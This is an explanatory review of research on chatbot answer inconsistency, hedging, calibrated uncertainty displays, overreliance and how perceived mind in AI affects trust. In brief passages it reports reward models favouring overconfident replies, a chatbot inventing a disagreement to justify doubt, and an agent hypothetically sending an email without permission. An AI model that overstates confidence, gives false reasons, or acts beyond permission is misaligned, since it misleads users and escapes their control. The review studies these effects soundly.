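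Lee and colleagues argue that conflict also makes people read more carefully. After adjusting for factors such as the share of correct passages, they found that conflict raised scores on three comprehension questions by about 0.13 standard deviations. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider" the information. However, the unadjusted averages were similar with and without conflict, and one of the three questions only asked for the main answer, so the score partly measures whether people chose the right country. The improvement appeared with two passages but not with three, so showing more answers may not help. All participants were asked about Nobel laureates, so the results might differ for a question that matters to them.

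Showing people two conflicting answers can help even if they can't tell which is right, because a model's answers conflict more often when it lacks the correct one. In the earlier example without fixed falsehoods, two draws disagree on 84% of unknown questions but only 18% of known ones. Suppose a user accepts 95% of answers when she sees only one or when two agree, but accepts the first answer only 70% of the time when they disagree. Over 100 questions, seeing a second answer would reduce the wrong answers she accepts from 38 to 29 and the right ones from 57 to about 53. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for her to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, so it might be worthwhile for medicine doses but not for film trivia.

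### Could software find the inconsistencies?

Few users will ask every question twice, so an interface might compare several replies and warn the user when they conflict. It would need a measure of consistency that matches people's judgments. Wu and colleagues had 2,976 participants rate how similar pairs of replies were in meaning. They used these ratings to score each reply's consistency as its average similarity to the other nine replies to the same prompt.

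The best existing automatic measure correlated at about 0.8 with these human scores, which Wu and colleagues consider too low for software to replace human judgement. Generating ten replies is also slow and expensive, so they tried combining 16 scores calculated from the model's token probabilities for a single reply. The combination matched human ratings about as well as the best existing measure. They tested only small open models and mostly short replies, so the match could differ for long answers from current assistants.

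A high correlation wouldn't be enough for a warning system, because replies can be similar in meaning and still contradict each other. Two replies to the puzzle about the three girls could be identical except that one names Keira and the other Clarissa, so they couldn't both be true. Conversely, two lists of good novels might share no titles and still be compatible. When Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT replies, the most common difference was a change of wording with the same content. A system that flagged every difference would produce many unnecessary warnings, which users might learn to ignore.

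Even a perfect measure of consistency would not detect false answers that a system gives every time. Wu and colleagues likewise argue that consistency may help predict accuracy but is a separate property.

### Do people check answers outside the laboratory?

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied and may read an AI's answers more carefully than they would at home. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied records of real conversations, which users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. They used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of cases, the user checked the answer, for example by asking for a source, or challenged it, for example by offering a correction. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

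Users may have checked some of the other 71% without the study detecting it. Someone who looked up the answer elsewhere, found that it was right and moved on would count as accepting it. The study also leaves out answers that received no reply, so it misses users who distrusted an answer and gave up on the chatbot. But it counts asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" as checking, even though this only produces more output from the same model. Users also had little to inspect within the conversations. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address.

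Surveys suggest that checking elsewhere is also uncommon. Ryser and colleagues cite one in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked it. These figures describe habits rather than single answers, so they can't be compared directly with the 28.7%.

Checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. Errors in technical work are often easy to notice because the program doesn't run, whereas a user who asks for a birthday poem has little to check.

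In the conversations Biswas and Lin analyzed, users challenged 34.6% of answers immediately after challenging the previous one, compared with 10.1% after accepting it. About three-quarters of this difference remained when the researchers shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation. Most of it therefore comes from some conversations containing more challenges throughout, perhaps because the user is an expert or the chatbot keeps failing at the task. Only the remaining quarter could reflect users becoming warier after catching a particular error.

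The study did not record whether answers were inconsistent, so it can't show how often users notice contradictions. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), an analysis of students' conversations with ChatGPT, students often caught wrong or contradictory answers and expressed frustration or asked for a correction. In one case, ChatGPT apologised and gave a different option as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Researchers could use the larger collections to measure how often users catch contradictions. They could mark each answer that contradicts an earlier one, then check whether users question those answers more often than others in the same conversation.

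## Does hedging reduce overreliance?

Hedging reduces overreliance, but only partly. In the most detailed experiment, people answered more medical questions correctly when an AI system opened some of its replies with "I'm not sure, but". They still agreed with about half of the wrong answers that carried this warning. Hedges help more when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong, but tests published in 2026 suggest that language models' hedges are at best a rough guide to which answers those are.

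Hedging and variation can occur separately. A chatbot might confidently name Keira in one reply and Clarissa in the next, which a user would notice only by comparing the replies. Or it might write "I'm not sure, but I think it's Clarissa" every time.

### Two ways of expressing doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. They randomly split the participants into four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw a fictional search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

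One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers included a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me that") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could also search the internet.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
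| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Right final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges differed significantly from plain answers in all four comparisons, while impersonal hedges did not in any. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, only the wish to use the system differed significantly, so the results are weak evidence that doubt should be expressed in the first person.

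Impersonal hedges also clearly reduced agreement with the answers that contained them. People in that group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. The gap was smaller in the first-person group (79.5% and 73.4%) and not significant. Perhaps "I'm not sure" makes people warier of the whole system, while "it's not clear" makes them warier of one answer. Participants' explanations fit this reading. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, which more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question.

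In an exploratory analysis of overreliance, people who saw unhedged answers got 33.0% of the questions right when the system was wrong, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. Accuracy was 52.0% when the wrong answers carried a first-person hedge and 48.0% when the hedge was impersonal, so hedging recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to wrong answers. People without AI still did best overall, though the system was wrong half the time, which made it easy to outperform.

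The plain answers all began with "Yes" or "No", and in the hedged answers the hedge replaced that word. Some people may have agreed less often because they had to work out the answer from the rest of the reply, rather than because of the uncertainty it expressed. A version beginning "I'm not sure, but yes" would have avoided this problem.

### Why models seldom sounded unsure

Strong hedges reduce reliance much more than weak ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of language models' reluctance to express uncertainty, measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

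The 4% is far below the 73% agreement with first-person hedges in the medical experiment. But "maybe it's" adds a second expression of doubt, and the medical answers came with an explanation and links. Participants could also have agreed with a medical answer after checking it, which isn't the same as relying on it.

Training may partly explain the reluctance. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, cite evidence that reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, tend to favour high confidence. Training a chatbot on users' preferences might also remove useful hedges, because the first-person hedges that helped people answer correctly also made them less keen to use the system.

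### What models know and what people think they know

A model can have information about its own reliability that its replies don't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 301 people and three models. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In an illustration from the paper, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

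The researchers looked for two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does. Someone who trusts every answer equally may have no calibration gap but will still have a discrimination gap.

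People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations were rewritten to open with wording that matched the model's internal confidence (low, medium or high), people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

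This is good evidence that well-placed hedges help people tell which answers to believe, which the medical experiment couldn't show because its hedges were random. However, the study mainly measured what people believed about an answer, not whether they acted on it. The researchers also chose the wording to match the model's confidence, which they read from its probabilities. A chatbot without such help has to match its wording to its confidence by itself.

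### Do models' hedges match their confidence?

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this match in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence in a reply, they generated more replies to the same question and counted how many contradicted that sentence. If 3 out of 20 did, for example, the model's confidence in the sentence would be 85%. They then averaged each model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used a given phrase, such as "I think".

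The test was lenient in letting a model use "perhaps" for things it was almost sure of, as long as it did so consistently. The reason was that a user could in principle learn what the model meant by the word.

The models' hedges were still a poor guide to their confidence. A model's average confidence for a phrase on one set of questions predicted its confidence on new questions of the same kind with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. The error rose to between 12 and 29 points on a different kind of question. Within one set, the averages for different phrases were close together, so a stronger hedge often meant little extra doubt.

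Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users of models like these would do better to notice whether a reply hedges than to compare "probably" with "possibly".

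This measure of confidence is based on how much a model's replies agree with each other. A model that repeats the same falsehood every time therefore counts as confident, and as right not to hedge.

People also disagree about what hedges mean. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages what probability an AI model's wording implied for its answer. English speakers' lower and upper bounds averaged 39% and 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest phrases as less confident. Only seven to ten people rated the phrases in each language, so the details may change with larger groups.

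A chatbot that writes "80% sure" is less vague than one that writes "probably", but it may be giving less reliable information. Terranova and colleagues compared four signals of models' confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then verbal hedges, and finally the percentages the models stated.

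### Scores, labels and highlighted words

A single hedge doesn't show which part of a long reply is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more specific ways to show uncertainty with 192 people and medical questions of the same kind, half of which the AI got wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole reply. Another saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, and a third saw text in which words the model had rated less probable were marked in darker red. A comparison group saw no scores.

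The red words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, versus 67.4% in the comparison group). The diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but it made them check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and also searched the web less. None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate.

The increase in agreement is less surprising given that a word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not whether the statement is true. A model may give a low probability to "large" because "big" would have worked as well, and a high probability to the name of the wrong drug. If a wrong answer contains few red words, readers may take that as a sign that it is correct. Villavicencio and colleagues also point out that models' uncertainty scores are often too low when the answer is wrong. Because the displays differed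 in style as well as detail, the study can't show that fine-grained marking in general has these effects. A diagram, for example, may discourage checking just because it takes time to read.

The largest comparison, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree", or no confidence cue. The confidence shown was high or low regardless of whether the answer was correct.

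People rated answers marked as high confidence slightly more accurate than those marked as low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). This gap is about as large as the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers. Percentages led to slightly less trust than labels. Once people learned whether the chatbot had been right, the kind of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. However, trust fell further after a wrong answer marked as high confidence than after one marked as low confidence.

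Warren and colleagues measured opinions of a screenshot, so their results are weak evidence of whether people would have acted on the answers. Their interviews with eight chatbot users may explain why percentages had so little effect. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. She would therefore check confident answers less, including wrong ones that could do harm.

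### Learning to correct for a system's confidence

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people learn with experience to discount what an overconfident AI says. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw an animation of coloured dots, the AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, and its confidence as a percentage. They said whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

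The AI was right half the time, and its confidence scores were sensible, too high, too low or reversed, depending on the group. With scores that were too high, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. People who saw sensible scores or scores that were too low ended up about as accurate. With reversed scores, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned to do much better than chance.

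Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the probability the person assigns to the AI being right, b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how much attention the person pays to the AI's confidence. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence.

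After each trial, b and w change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. Suppose the AI reports 80% confidence and the person, using the starting values, gives it an 83% chance of being right (v = 83%). If the AI is wrong, the error is 0.83. With a learning rate of 0.18 (chosen for illustration), b falls to about 0.45 and w to about 0.48, so the next time the AI reports 80% confidence, the person gives it a 75% chance of being right.

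The experiment gave people nearly ideal conditions for this. They got feedback after every answer, and someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right, and verbal hedges are much less informative than these scores. What a user learns about a chatbot's "probably" from cooking questions also may not apply to tax questions, because the confidence behind a phrase changes between tasks.

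### When hedging makes things worse

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedging a right answer lowered people's accuracy, from 92.2% to 89.2% with a first-person hedge and from 94.8% to 83.1% with an impersonal one. Hedging a wrong answer raised accuracy, from 43.6% to 52.0% with a first-person hedge and from 32.8% to 48.0% with an impersonal one. Whether hedging helps overall therefore depends on how often the assistant is right and which answers it hedges.

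Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its users react to hedges as these participants did. The table shows how many questions the users would get right.

| The assistant hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82 | 82 |
| On every answer | 82 | 76 |
| Only on its 20 wrong answers | 84 | 85 |
| Only on its 80 right answers | 80 | 73 |

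Hedging on every answer doesn't help here and can do considerable harm. At these rates, first-person hedges on every answer would help only if the assistant were right less than about 74% of the time, and impersonal ones only if it were right less than about 57% of the time. The system in the experiment was right 50% of the time, which is why even randomly placed hedges improved people's answers. The same random hedges could do harm in a more accurate assistant.

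The rates come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, so the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken seriously. The calculation also assumes that people react to a constant hedge as they do to an occasional one, but they would probably stop noticing a constant one. The major chatbots already display a general warning that they can make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers anyway. In the learning equation, a constant hedge can affect a user's baseline trust but can't help her decide which answers to check.

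Even perfectly placed hedges would reduce overreliance only modestly in this example, because many people accept a hedged wrong answer. A stronger phrase might reduce it more, but would also lead more people to reject correct answers that were hedged.

### Does "I'm not sure" suggest a mind?

"I'm not sure" attributes a state of mind to the speaker. If such phrases made people see a chatbot as humanlike, hedging could make the chatbot seem like someone to rely on and so lose some of its benefit.

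The direct evidence suggests that first-person hedges do little, if anything, to increase anthropomorphism. Kim and colleagues measured it with four items from the Godspeed questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.07 for plain answers, 3.00 for first-person hedges and 3.13 for impersonal ones, with no significant differences. Given the standard errors, first-person hedges are unlikely to have raised the score by more than about 0.2 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

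That leaves the question open for ordinary chatbots. The questionnaire could have missed a change in perceived agency or experience, and participants read eight prepared answers rather than talking with the system. Some participants did write about the system as if it were a person. One wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time." Another thought it expressed doubt "to appear more human".

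In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt varied humanlike language and information about uncertainty separately. They showed 606 people in an online panel a two-minute video in which a first responder asks a chatbot about a burning building. The chatbot wrote either like a person or like a machine. Participants got no information about its reliability, learned that it was about 75% correct, or learned this and also saw colours marking the more and less certain parts of its replies.

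Humanlike language raised the anthropomorphism score from 2.86 to 3.09 out of 5. Kellij and Kerstholt did not test whether the reliability information affected this score, but there is no sign of an effect in the averages. With humanlike language, the average score was 3.13 without reliability information, 3.00 with the percentage and 3.15 with the colours. These averages are weak evidence about the effect of "I'm not sure", though, because percentages and colours don't imply that anyone is in doubt.

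The uncertainty information had no clear effect on trust either. Trust was slightly higher among people who were given no information about the chatbot's reliability. The reported p-value for this effect is just short of significance (p = 0.072), but the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. When the chatbot wrote like a person, participants who had received reliability information also remembered fewer details of the emergency.

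Ulmer and others (2026), cited by Terranova and colleagues, argue for "anthropomimetic" uncertainty, meaning that chatbots should express doubt more as people do. There is a good case for this, since people use hedges to show how committed they are to a statement and generally find hedges more intuitive than numbers, which even experts misread. If hedging doesn't make a system seem more human, as the medical experiment suggests, the main objection to the proposal is somewhat weaker.

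A more serious problem is that a model can hedge like a person without being uncertain. When a doctor says "I'm not sure", the patient can usually assume that she would have said something else if she were sure. Liu and Cohan's results give users much less reason to assume this of a language model, though users may be more likely to assume it when the hedge sounds more natural.

Impersonal wording avoids implying a speaker and can give the user a reason for the doubt, such as disagreement between studies, but that reason has to be true. In one of the low-confidence replies that Warren and colleagues wrote for their experiment, the chatbot calculates a block's acceleration from Newton's second law and then warns that "there may be disagreement in the math world". No such disagreement exists, so the warning would mislead a user who took it seriously.

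## Does seeing a mind in an AI system make people trust it more?

People who think an AI system is intelligent tend to accept more of its advice, but people who think it is conscious do not. Making a chatbot seem more human has, on average, had little effect on trust. Unpredictability could raise trust by making a chatbot seem more like an agent, if people trust agents more than mindless programs. But it should also make the chatbot seem less reliable, and theories of trust in machines have long treated predictability as a reason for trust.

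### Two opposite routes

Suppose researchers compare a predictable chatbot with an unpredictable one, measuring everything in standard deviations (all numbers here are invented). The unpredictable chatbot scores 0.4 higher on perceived agency, and each unit of agency raises trust by 0.3, so the effect through agency is 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.12. It also scores 0.5 lower on perceived reliability, and each unit of reliability raises trust by 0.6, so the effect through reliability is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30. The total effect is −0.18, a modest loss of trust.

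The total depends heavily on the details, as two variations show.

| | Through agency | Through reliability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | +0.12 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| Reliability falls by only 0.2 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Agency lowers trust by 0.3 per unit | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.42 |

If reliability falls by only 0.2, a study that measures only trust will find no effect, however many people take part. Researchers might then conclude that unpredictability doesn't matter, although it has changed what people think of the chatbot in two ways. Even with the original numbers, a study would need about 485 people per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the total effect.

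Measuring agency and reliability as well as trust would reveal the opposing changes, but would not fully establish how these changes affect trust. Randomly assigning people to more or less predictable chatbots can show that unpredictability raises perceived agency, but not that perceived agency then raises trust, because someone who is enthusiastic about technology may rate both highly. Much of the evidence linking perceived mind to trust has the same weakness.

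### A self-driving car called Iris

The best-known experiment on whether seeing a mind in a machine increases trust predates today's chatbots. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The voice gave the explanations that the experimenter gave the second group.

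Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Iris scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than the plain self-driving car on these questions and 0.48 standard deviations higher on an overall measure of trust.

The difference in trust came mainly from people's reactions to a staged crash, in which another vehicle hit their car. Those with Iris stayed calmer, judging by their heart rate and how startled they looked on video. In the questionnaire they filled in before the crash, trust did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars.

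Calmness may not be a good measure of trust, since a pleasant voice can relax people regardless of what they think of the driving. The questionnaire showed much more trust in the plain self-driving car than in the ordinary car, but people were no calmer in it during the crash.

Waytz and colleagues also report that perceived mind statistically explained the differences in trust. But this analysis included the ordinary car, and perceived mind differed most between the ordinary car and the plain self-driving one. The result may largely reflect people's belief that a self-driving car is smarter than an ordinary one, and better at driving itself.

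The questions about mind and trust also overlap. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) adapted them for a plain-text translation program and surveyed 306 people. Perceived agency was strongly associated with trust (standardised coefficient 0.67). However, the agency questions were about how well the program could choose the best translation, and the trust questions were about how far people trusted it to translate accurately. A statistical measure of the overlap was 0.87, and researchers usually want it below 0.85 or 0.90 before they treat two scales as measuring different things.

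Good output could raise ratings of both agency and trust without either one affecting the other. For simple stories, people who saw more faithful translations rated the program higher on agency (6.8 versus 5.8 out of 10) and trust (7.4 versus 6.7). The two groups took part at different times, so the translations may not be the only reason for the difference. If good performance does explain much of the link between agency and trust, the link may not hold for a chatbot that seems like an agent because it behaves erratically.

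### Intelligence, consciousness and advice

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined different kinds of mental state separately, and looked at what people did as well as what they said. In the study, 410 American adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people in an earlier study and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

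Before or after this task, participants rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. The ratings formed two groups, which the researchers call intelligence and experience. Intelligence includes planning, choosing, reasoning and knowing, so it is close to what this field calls agency. Experience includes fear, happiness and guilt. The average ratings were 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

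When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often. Among those who attributed almost no experience to it, an intelligence rating ten points higher was associated with about three more switches per 100 conflicts. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT tended to switch less.

Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT had a weak negative correlation with switching to follow its advice (−0.10). The data were about 50 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was a positive one. Yet people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Researchers using only a questionnaire would therefore have found the link with trust without learning that these people did not take more advice.

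Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as more volatile, biased or unpredictable. If they are right, the two routes are connected, because seeing feelings in a chatbot would make it seem less reliable. They did not measure how predictable people found ChatGPT, so this is a guess.

All these results are correlational. People who are impressed by AI in general may both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and follow its advice. Following the advice also didn't help, since accuracy was 62.7% before it and 63.1% after. The task was purely factual, and people might trust a chatbot more for seeming capable of emotion when they want relationship advice.

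It is also unclear how the result applies to an erratic chatbot, because the intelligence score combines choosing and deciding with knowing and remembering. A chatbot that keeps changing its answer might seem better at making its own choices but worse at knowing things, and the correlation doesn't show which of these matters for trust.

### Making a chatbot seem more human

Experiments that change the chatbot's behavior avoid some of these problems. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, used prompts to change how Google's Gemini 2.0 behaved in conversations with 115 people, mostly young adults. The prompts varied its warmth and competence for about half the participants, and two kinds of empathy (understanding the user's point of view and sharing the user's feelings) for the rest. The table shows how much average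 ratings, on a seven-point scale, changed from the lowest level of each trait to the highest.

| Trait increased | How humanlike | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Understanding the user's view | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +0.49 | No significant change |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no clear effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Warmth had the largest effect on how humanlike it seemed but raised trust much less than competence did.

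Even the effect of warmth on trust may come partly from perceived competence rather than humanlikeness. Participants rated the warmest chatbot 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. When the researchers raised competence directly, trust rose by about 0.78 points for each point of perceived competence. At that rate, the extra 0.40 points would add about 0.31 points of trust, roughly half the effect of warmth.

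The participants saw several versions of the chatbot one after another, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be in ordinary use. Kadambi and colleagues think people trust AI for its coherence and stability more than its friendliness, but did not vary consistency separately from other kinds of competence.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Each person chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name, used emoji, wrote informally and warmly, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The least humanlike version was neutral and factual, and always replied quickly.

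Participants then played a game for real money. They started with 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the AI decided how much to return.

People rated the humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the machinelike one, but sent both almost exactly the same number of points. The humanlike version did not seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious to them either. If trust depends mainly on perceived ability, people had little reason to trust it more.

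Humanlikeness could still affect trust. It rose by 0.39 points in this experiment, about a third of a standard deviation. If each standard deviation of humanlikeness raised trust by 0.3, as agency does in the invented example, trust would rise by only about 0.1. The experiment could rule out only effects of 0.2 or more.

The effect may also differ between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased how much people said they trusted the AI. In Japan, the version with a humanlike style but no added warmth reduced it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. But each version had only about 100 participants per country. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the machinelike one on six outcomes in six countries, so about five could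 appear significant by chance. The country differences are therefore best treated as hypotheses.

Correlations and experiments can give quite different results, even within one study. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave 1,256 people investment advice from a chatbot with a humanlike or machinelike picture, name and writing style. These features changed how humanlike the chatbot seemed but had no significant effect on trust. Yet people who saw it as more humanlike trusted its competence more (a correlation of 0.39) and felt more emotional trust in it (0.59).

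The correlations could reflect differences between people, but the experiment was also a weak test. The fully humanlike version seemed only 0.35 standard deviations more humanlike than the fully machinelike one. Even if the whole correlation with emotional trust were causal, emotional trust would differ between the two versions by only about 0.21 standard deviations. A comparison of two groups of about 157 people each would fail to detect a difference that small more than half the time.

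In the same data, humanlikeness was linked to the perceived risk of following the advice by two opposing routes. Each extra point of humanlikeness went with 0.218 points more trust in competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk, so the effect through trust in competence was −0.07. The remaining direct association between humanlikeness and perceived risk was +0.154, which made the total +0.084. These are also correlations, and the direct association was no longer significant in another analysis by Reani and colleagues.

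### Ability and intentions

A person can trust an agent's ability without trusting its intentions. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent* (2025), a review of research on unsettlingly humanlike agents, describes a common way to divide trust into beliefs about an agent's ability, benevolence (good intentions) and integrity (reliability and sticking to ethical principles).

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) found that perceived mind relates differently to different parts of trust. Among users of an AI assistant built into an online platform, perceived intelligence was most strongly associated with trust in the assistant's ability (0.65) and least strongly with trust in its benevolence (0.36). When the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, seeing the assistant as like a person was associated with more trust in its benevolence (0.34), but not clearly with more trust in its ability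 or integrity. These are again correlations, and people who like an assistant may be more inclined to see it as a person.

Waytz and colleagues explicitly limited their prediction about the car to people's confidence in its ability. They expected the same effect for a "warbot" built to kill, which should seem deadlier and more sinister if it appears able to plan. Someone could be confident that such a robot would do its job and fear it for that reason.

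Greater ability can make an agent a worse choice for a user who doubts that it is on her side. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and each success gains the user one point if the agent is on her side and loses her one point if it isn't. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it is on her side, she expects to gain 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.54 points, compared with 0.30 from an agent that succeeds only half the time. If she thinks the chance is only 30%, she expects to lose 0.36 points with the more capable agent and 0.20 with the less capable one.

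A user normally has to judge only whether a tool works. If she starts to see it as wilful, she also has to work out what it wants, which is hard when it behaves erratically. This might explain why ChatGPT's nonsensical replies unsettled novices, who saw them as the system acting on its own, and why drivers became suspicious of a robot that offered them ten dollars to park. In both cases, people looked for a motive and some imagined a bad one. For such people, the effect of agency on trust could be negative, as in the last row of the table of invented numbers, and both routes would then lower trust.

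The game in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study mostly tested trust in the AI's intentions, because the AI needed no special skill to return points. The researchers also told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. Players who believed this had good reason to send nothing, however friendly the chatbot had been. The warning may have reduced any effect of humanlike design, so the result might not apply to chatbots that people assume are there to help them.

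Intentions matter more when a system takes actions as well as giving advice. *Assistant or Actor* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, points out that users then have to judge both whether the agent should have acted and whether it did the job correctly. If an agent wrote an excellent email but sent it without permission, users would have reason to trust its ability more and its integrity less.

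People may also trust a chatbot too much if it seems to have a will of its own. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from AI, warns that mistaking a chatbot for a moral agent may encourage blind trust by creating an illusion of human closeness. It adds that people who see a lot of agency in an AI may feel that they are acting on its decisions rather than their own. These concerns come from the AI ethics literature, not from measured effects.

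Finally, people who lose trust in a chatbot don't always use it less. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many kept using chatbots after serious errors because they felt the chatbots made them more capable. One medical student laughed off an invented figure in investment advice, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." But the study recruited only daily users, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on chatbots after a bad mistake.

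## Does unpredictability change blame and moral concern?

Unpredictability might increase people's blame of an AI system more than their moral concern for it (the view that its treatment matters for its own sake). This is an inference from separate findings. None of the experiments below tested whether changing an AI system's predictability affects blame or concern, and the closest ones give the inference mixed support.

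### Agency and blame, experience and concern

The inference starts from a link between mind perception and moral judgement. In the 2007 survey that separated agency from experience, people also judged which entities deserved rights and which were responsible for their actions. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) reports that perceived agency correlated with responsibility and perceived experience with rights. A puppy seems able to feel but not to plan much, so people protect it and don't blame it for injustice. A corporation seems able to plan but not to feel much, so people hold it responsible but grant it few rights.

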